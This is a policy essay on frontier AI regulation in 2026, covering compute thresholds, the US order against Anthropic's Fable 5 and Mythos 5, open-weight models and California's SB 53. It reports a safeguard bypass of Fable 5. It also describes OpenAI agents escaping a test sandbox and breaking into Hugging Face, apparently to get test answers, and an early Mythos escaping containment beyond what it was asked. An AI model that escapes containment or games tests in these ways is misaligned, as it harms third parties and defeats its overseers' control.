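Regular updates help only if they are quick enough. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a threshold that was right in January would be three times as high as it should be by the following January, even if legislators adopted each recommendation at once.

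The review may also favour compute over capability. According to the California Department of Technology, the review must consider whether developers can tell early that a definition covers them, whether the decision is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold meets all three criteria fairly well, while a capability test gives results late and leads to complicated disputes. None of these criteria concerns how well the definition identifies dangerous models, although the department must also keep the definitions in line with technological and scientific developments.

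### The dispute over 10^25

The choice between the European and American thresholds became a political dispute in October 2026. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, criticised a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its 10^25 FLOP threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

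Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objections that leading models took around 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller firms. If compliance costs $5 million a year, for example, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend 5% of its revenue on it, and a company with $10 billion would spend 0.05%. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval.

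McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison with 10^27. If Anthropic trained models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, those models exceeded a 10^25 threshold by less than a factor of ten. He said the company had always regarded California's 10^26 as a starting point and had recommended the lower figure since June. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believed it trained its models more efficiently and so had more of them between the two thresholds.

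Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and a rule that burdens many of its models could still help it by burdening smaller rivals more. But publishing this evidence also hurts the company, because competitors can now see roughly how little compute it needs. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the evidence supports the narrower claim that a 10^26 threshold misses some highly capable models.

Sacks's concern about start-ups applies mainly if the bill has no test of company size. Anthropic's June proposal had one that exempted smaller companies completely, so a start-up that spent $14 million on a training run would have no duties until it became a large company. If the bill had no such exemption, Sacks would be right that the 10^25 threshold would cover far more than the leading laboratories, and the number of companies covered would grow as computing became cheaper.

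The same exemption would cover a small company that distilled a dangerous model from a larger one, even if the compute threshold were lowered. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings, as published by AGORA, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

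## Can a government restrict a class of models in practice?

A government can restrict a model within hours if the model runs only on computers the developer controls. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about two of its models, and the company switched both off for every customer that night. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can take back the copies. A government can forbid publication in advance, but only by developers in its jurisdiction, and in early December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Chinese.

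### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that could help with a cyberattack). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defensive work.

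A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Fortune (2026) quotes the order's assurance that the reviews were not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's.

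The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail.

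On 26 June the department let Anthropic's foreign staff and selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Semafor reported that the White House also asked OpenAI that week to limit its next model to users the government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

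The department withdrew all the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to test important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to such commitments.

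The restriction therefore began as a rule about two named models and ended partly in return for promises about the developer's conduct. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the promises mattered compared with the new classifier. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He also wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

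### Did the order cover the right models?

Anthropic says the bypass revealed no ability unique to Fable 5. It tried the one working demonstration from Amazon's report on eight other models, and all eight could reproduce it. They included its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, the order was badly under-inclusive, since it removed Fable 5 but left at least eight models that could do the same thing.

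The government described a much more serious problem. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing that assessment.

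A better argument for the order than the demonstration itself is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos. A narrow bypass is some evidence that a broader one exists, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one. But the same is true of every capable model with safeguards. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

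The order also affected more people than it targeted. It was aimed at foreign nationals, but American citizens lost access to both models too because the company couldn't tell the two groups apart. Some of those citizens were using the models to protect computer networks. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that the order was meant to stop attackers but hurt defenders. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes a similar complaint and adds that the government had chosen voluntary review only ten days before the order.

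A developer that checked its customers' identities could comply with such an order more precisely. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider controls of this kind. Whether a restriction on a model affects the intended people can therefore depend on the developer's conduct, in particular how well it already knows its users.

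### Was it legal?

Export control law governs what American companies send abroad. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

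The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but that the firm knows of no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person in every country.

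The most doubtful step was treating use of a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department issued opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

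Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against a reply the department might make, that access gives away the technology because users can distil a model from its answers. Under export rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though an engineer could reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. The essay calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain.

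Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic. He thought a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed.

He also considered a control on the weights alone, which would have a stronger legal basis because the weights are the technology. It would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

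Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The government gave no sign of abandoning its legal theory after it lifted the controls. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part in the voluntary reviews. He also said that such letters did not need other departments' approval.

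### The missing criteria

The letter named two models but gave no test that other developers could use to judge whether their own models might be next. Under a compute threshold, developers can at least tell whether their models are covered. The reason for ending the restriction was also unclear. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the letter of 26 June credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on risks but did not describe them.

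In early August the leading AI companies agreed to a framework for the voluntary reviews, but the administration decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it used or which "trusted partners" would get early access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". There may be a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them, but that does not justify hiding which models have to be tested or what happens to those that fail.

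The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was still "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" in August. The criticism of the criteria is fair, but the evidence for "regularly preventing" is much weaker. The documented cases are the order against Anthropic, which came three days after the models' release, and the request to OpenAI, which led the company to start with a limited release. Both date from June, and the group's summary names no later case.

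The reviews also did not stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The government may have delayed other models in private, and this is hard to rule out because the process is secret, but the public record does not show a continuing series of blocked releases.

The same group proposes a way to keep the speed of the June order without its vagueness. Senior officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order of 12 June would have expired at 5:21 pm the following Monday unless the government had gone to court. Bills in Congress would also create a statutory power to block models, and Anthropic supports having such a power.

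Competitors used the episode to sell alternatives. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to consider open-weight models. These sales pitches don't show how many customers switched, but they point to the kind of substitution that followed bans on guns, drugs and chemicals. The August framework may add to this substitution because, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), it applies only to closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

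### What changes once the weights are public?

Anthropic could fix Fable 5 because every request passed through its systems, so the classifier it added applied to all users. If the weights had been public, people who wanted to misuse the model could have run their own copies without the classifier. They could also have trained the model further until it stopped refusing dangerous requests.

Rules on a developer's conduct after release are therefore mostly ineffective for open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor how people use the model, suspend an abusive customer or switch the model off. A law can still govern what the developer does before publication, such as which data it trains on, how thoroughly it tests the model and whether it publishes the weights. It can also punish people who use the model to commit crimes, if the police can find them.

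A ban on possessing the weights would be hard to enforce. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has about 3 trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, the model is about 1.5 terabytes and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Existing copies would stay in circulation, as older large-capacity magazines did after the US assault weapons ban, and copying a file costs far less than making a magazine.

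Running such a large model is harder to hide. It would need about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost about $40 an hour to rent at $2 per chip-hour. A government could forbid cloud companies from running a particular model, and could inspect data centres instead of hard drives. But it could not inspect data centres abroad, and smaller models distilled from the banned one would run on much less hardware.

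American export controls would probably not help either, because they exempt software that has already been widely disseminated. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, Anthropic might plausibly claim this exemption even for Fable 5, and it fits published weights much better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban during the summer and decided against it.

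### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Before publishing them, it tried to make the model less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results on Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

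A version trained without the data cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot released solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that succeeds four times out of five is still very useful to an attacker. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%, so removing the data cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

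One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Moonshot says its new model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A company can leave documents about attacks out of the training data, but leaving out everything that teaches a model how software works would make the product worse. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could also train the model on the missing material.

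Moonshot did this voluntarily, and a conduct rule could require every developer to do the same. Such a rule would have let Moonshot publish a model that solved 81% of the tasks, because the company had taken the required care. A capability threshold would depend only on the score. The table applies two hypothetical limits to the figures Moonshot reported, including its result for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

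| Model | Score | May publish weights if the limit is 50%? | May publish weights if the limit is 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | No | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | No | No |

If the threshold is 85%, Moonshot has a strong reason to remove the data, because it could then publish the model. If the threshold is 50%, removing the data is not enough, and Moonshot would have to find a better method or keep the weights private. Either limit would need a test that the developer did not design and run itself. The Decoder reported that the UK's tests found Kimi K3's cyber abilities far behind those of frontier models, although it scored close to them on popular benchmarks.

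### How much time does a restriction buy?

If open-weight models soon match closed ones, restricting a closed model only delays the spread of its abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay. For each open-weight model, it gives the time between the first publicly available closed model reaching the same score on a general index of ability and the open-weight model releasing its weights to the public.

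Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. Earlier open-weight models fell in a similar range, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the best laboratories' models and those anyone can download is probably wider.

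Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and its weights became public 148 days after Fable 5's release. Even if the Commerce Department had never lifted its order, anyone with enough hardware could have run a model with a better general score from then on.

The delay appears to be longer for the abilities that worried the government. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models released six to seven months earlier. Restricting a closed model might also lengthen the delay, because open-weight developers could no longer train on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of this kind of training.

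A head start of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. Mythos 5 went first to organisations that could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The June order interrupted that work for two weeks, and for longer at the foreign organisations taking part.

### Limiting release above a capability level

The case for restricting the release of dangerous open-weight models is that publication is irreversible. If a company discovers a problem in a closed model, it can change the safeguards or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did. The decision to publish an open-weight model is the last chance to prevent misuse and the last point at which a regulator can deal with one identifiable company. A rule that applied only to models that test above a set level of ability would not affect most open-weight models.

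Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that open models keep a few companies from controlling AI. It reports that the best open model scored within three points of the leading closed model on one index, at 60% of the price. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

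These examples are a good argument against banning open weights in general, but a weak one against a high capability threshold, which would not affect a model that recognises diseased leaves. The argument about price and competition is stronger because it concerns the large models a threshold would cover. If a rule kept those models private, companies that now run their own copies would have to buy access from a developer.

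Defenders also have a reason to want open weights. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can examine its software without sending confidential code to another company, and a government can't suddenly take the model away by sending a letter. But attackers get the same tool, and whether it does more good than harm depends partly on how fast each side acts. If the hospital takes six months to install a repair, an attacker who uses the model to find the flaw in a day has months to exploit it.

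Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium, because it is hard to contain and easy to adapt, and concludes that defence deserves more attention. The comparison fits weights that people have already downloaded, but the June order showed that it fits less well when a model exists only in its developer's data centres.

The greater difficulty with a release limit is that it applies only within a country's borders. Suppose the United States had banned the publication of any model that scored as high as Fable 5 on Raschka's index. The ban would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but not Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher. American users could still have downloaded the Chinese model, so the ban would mainly have hurt the American company that obeyed it. An agreement that included China would avoid this. Without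 one, a national limit does the most good when the country's developers are ahead of those abroad, because only then does it keep the public from getting an ability that no foreign developer has already published.

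## Can rules on developers' conduct prevent harm before it happens?

Rules on developers' conduct can prevent harm if they require precautions that would stop it and someone checks that developers take them. The frontier AI laws in force in 2026 only partly meet these conditions. They mostly require developers to write and follow their own safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI already had duties of this kind in July 2026, when its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into another company's computers during a test.

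### Supervising the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, a figure they offer only as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop AI at the frontier. A regulator would examine how each firm trains, tests, guards and uses all its models, instead of one model at a time.

A pill does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, so drug regulators can concentrate on the product. But a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. Most AI systems are more like the bank's product, because the developer keeps running and changing them while attackers look for new ways to misuse them. An open-weight model is closer to the pill, since its developer has no control over the copies.

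A rule about individual models can miss dangers that come from the rest of the company. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems the company relies on for safety, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to watch for such dangers. If a developer uses a model internally to trade in financial markets, the risk depends on the developer's trading strategy and other software as well as on the model.

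Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks information about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model trained on secret data about how to make them. A regulator who tested either model alone might not be worried. Hundreds of small models working together could also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each was trained with too little compute to meet a regulatory threshold.

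Some of these gaps come from narrow duties rather than from the choice of trigger. California's SB 53 has a compute trigger, but it already requires large developers to address internal use, internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law like this would bring many of the benefits they want. But the safety plans it requires cover only models above the compute threshold, so a team of small models could fall outside them. Its security provision also mentions weights but not training methods.

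Regulating the company also means regulators don't have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so requiring a full report after every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found, and report separately before any decision that could greatly increase the risk.

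They do not commit to particular duties. The lightest duty they discuss is disclosure. A stricter regime might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. The harm an entity-based rule prevents therefore depends far more on which of these duties it imposes than on the $1 billion figure.

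### Split companies and smaller developers

One objection is that a company could escape the rule by splitting up. Suppose Pellworth, the imaginary developer with a $1.2 billion research budget, moved half its research into a second company. Each would spend $600 million, well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this trick before. Bank regulators, for example, treat companies under common control as one. They add that evasion would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. Their answer is convincing, and California already counts affiliates' revenue in its size test.

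If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a rule covering only the largest companies would miss many smaller developers of dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a rule would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would bring new risks. But they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

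That concession matters more now than when they made it in July 2025, because developers can distil capable models cheaply and the strongest open-weight model is Chinese. An American rule based on research spending could bind foreign companies that sell in the United States, but not people who run published weights.

### How the duties work

California mainly requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text of SB 53 published by AGORA, the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them and how it manages risks from using its models internally. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

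The developer chooses most of what it promises. Suppose Pellworth writes that it will not release a model that passes a certain hacking test until an outside laboratory has checked the safeguards. If it releases such a model without the check, it breaks the law. If it had promised only to consider an outside check, the same release would be legal. Pellworth can also weaken its promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

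SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The state can therefore learn of a risk before a model's release, rather than from a report published on release day. But the law doesn't give the office power to stop an experiment that looks dangerous.

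Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, but they can help prevent a second accident if the state learns from them and tells other developers in time. The reports are confidential, however, and the office's first public summary, which will combine the incidents and leave out names, is not due until 2027.

Whistleblower protection helps expose problems that a company hides. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees. The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while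 training a model may not qualify, though an older California law still protects employees who report illegal conduct.

An audit could show whether a company does what it promised in its framework. California does not require audits, but Illinois's new law does. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says an examiner should ask both whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. A company that promises very little can keep its promises and still have an inadequate framework. ARI would let private auditors help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but leave the government to judge whether the frameworks are good enough.

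Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the company they examine chooses and pays them, because they may lose the next contract if their report is harsh. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut emissions.

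ARI proposes similar protections for AI. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could depend too heavily on one client, and auditors would rotate. In the long run, the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. But ARI thinks there is no healthy market for AI auditors yet, so government examiners would have to do all the work at first.

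### The first year of California's law

People outside the state government and the companies can only partly judge how well developers have complied since January 2026. They can read the published frameworks, but incident reports, internal-risk summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't count the reported incidents or compare that number with how many occurred.

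ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Governor Gavin Newsom's judgement that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Ziosi and colleagues see the law more favourably, as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. They say California trusts companies to design their own precautions, because the companies have most of the expertise, and lets public bodies check their claims. The two views are compatible. The state can sue a company that lies about its precautions, but SB 53 provides no inspectors to check routinely for such lies.

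SB 53 should make the most difference to companies that previously disclosed little. Lawfare gives the example of xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, which drew criticism for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting. The law requires such companies to publish a framework, but it sets no minimum length or standard of quality beyond listing the subjects the framework must cover. Because a short, vague framework is harder to violate than a detailed one, the law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

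Companies appear to be promising less, although nobody has shown that the law is the cause. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a safety index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. A legal minimum would prevent this, because a company could change its own plan but not go below the minimum.

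### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signers, but not Amazon.

The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord set no dates, but the companies and the administration agreed on some in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX made the commitments for its subsidiary xAI.

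| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Bring its own minimum standards for those safeguards into effect | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

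The promise to hire auditors goes further than California's law. But the auditors have no deadline, and they may have little to examine at first, since the companies can hire them a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due. Those standards are also internal to each company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

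The accord may still have some legal effect. If a company publicly promises to hire an auditor and doesn't, a state could argue that it misled the public, much as California now argues about OpenAI's earlier safety promises. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

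### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

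California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test.

OpenAI probably came under California's frontier law at the time, because the Carnegie Endowment had reported in 2025 that outside analysts put one of its recent models above the law's compute threshold. OpenAI also had a separate agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had cleared its change of corporate structure in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes the agreement as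 binding and says it required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

| Duty on OpenAI | Source | Effect on the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | SB 53 | Did not prevent it; the harm was far below the law's definition of catastrophe |
| Send the state summaries of its internal-risk assessments | SB 53 | Could have warned the state, which had no power under SB 53 to stop the test |
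| Report critical safety incidents | SB 53 | Probably did not apply, and would have come too late |
| Have a committee review each model's safety and security | 2025 agreement | Did not prevent it |
| Avoid misleading the public or creating a public nuisance | General state law | Did not prevent it; the state sued four months later |

SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations is narrower than KQED reported. KQED said that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in and that it expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and no one has reported any from the break-in. But one definition, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. That definition exempts only tests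 designed to provoke that behaviour.

OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exemption might not apply. It is less clear that the agents' conduct met the rest of the definition, or that the models exceeded the compute threshold. OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities anyway, but a reporting law is too narrow if it may not cover one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

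A more specific duty might have prevented the break-in. Afterwards, OpenAI said it was creating more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. A rule could have required such precautions before any company tested a model's hacking ability with the safeguards off. The rule would have had to cover internal testing, because a duty that began at release would have come too late for the unreleased model. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the company's activities as a whole.

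Legislators could have written such a rule only if someone had foreseen the danger, as some people had. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that a focus of the job had been models breaking through a company's own systems to reach their objectives. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to, then went further than the researcher had asked. The companies knew about the risk months before July, but no law required them to act on it in a particular way.

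### California's lawsuit

Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI within weeks, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California then investigated the company and sued it on 16 November. Xinhua reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Both claims rest on general laws that apply to companies of any size, regardless of how much compute they use.

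Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. The complaint claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

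OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also described steps OpenAI has taken since July, including detailed technical reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other laboratories have the same problem, that is a good reason for a rule that covers all of them, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, which the court has yet to decide.

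The state wants each of two OpenAI entities to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, too little to influence a company of this size. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers deceived, and the total could then be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and the court to order changes in how the company operates. Such an order would be a conduct rule for one company, but a judge would write it after the harm, whereas a legislature could write one beforehand.

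In August, OpenAI called on California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had originally opposed the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards?

The law could make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how to avoid it, instead of prescribing precautions. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

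The party that knows most about a risk is usually best placed to choose the precautions. Frontier developers know far more about their own models than legislators do, which favours liability. But a developer's knowledge can also be poor: OpenAI did not realise for days that its own agents had attacked another company. A regulator that collects reports from every large developer may notice a pattern that no single developer could see. Because knowledge is divided in this way, reporting duties and broad safety goals seem preferable to detailed technical instructions, which may soon be out of date.

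Liability works less well when the harm could exceed everything that whoever causes it owns. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 1% risk each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so a precaution that removed the risk for $300 million a year would be well worth the cost. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its expected liability is $200 million a year, and it saves money by taking the risk. A rule requiring the precaution solves this problem. The argument does not apply to harm on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI could easily pay for.

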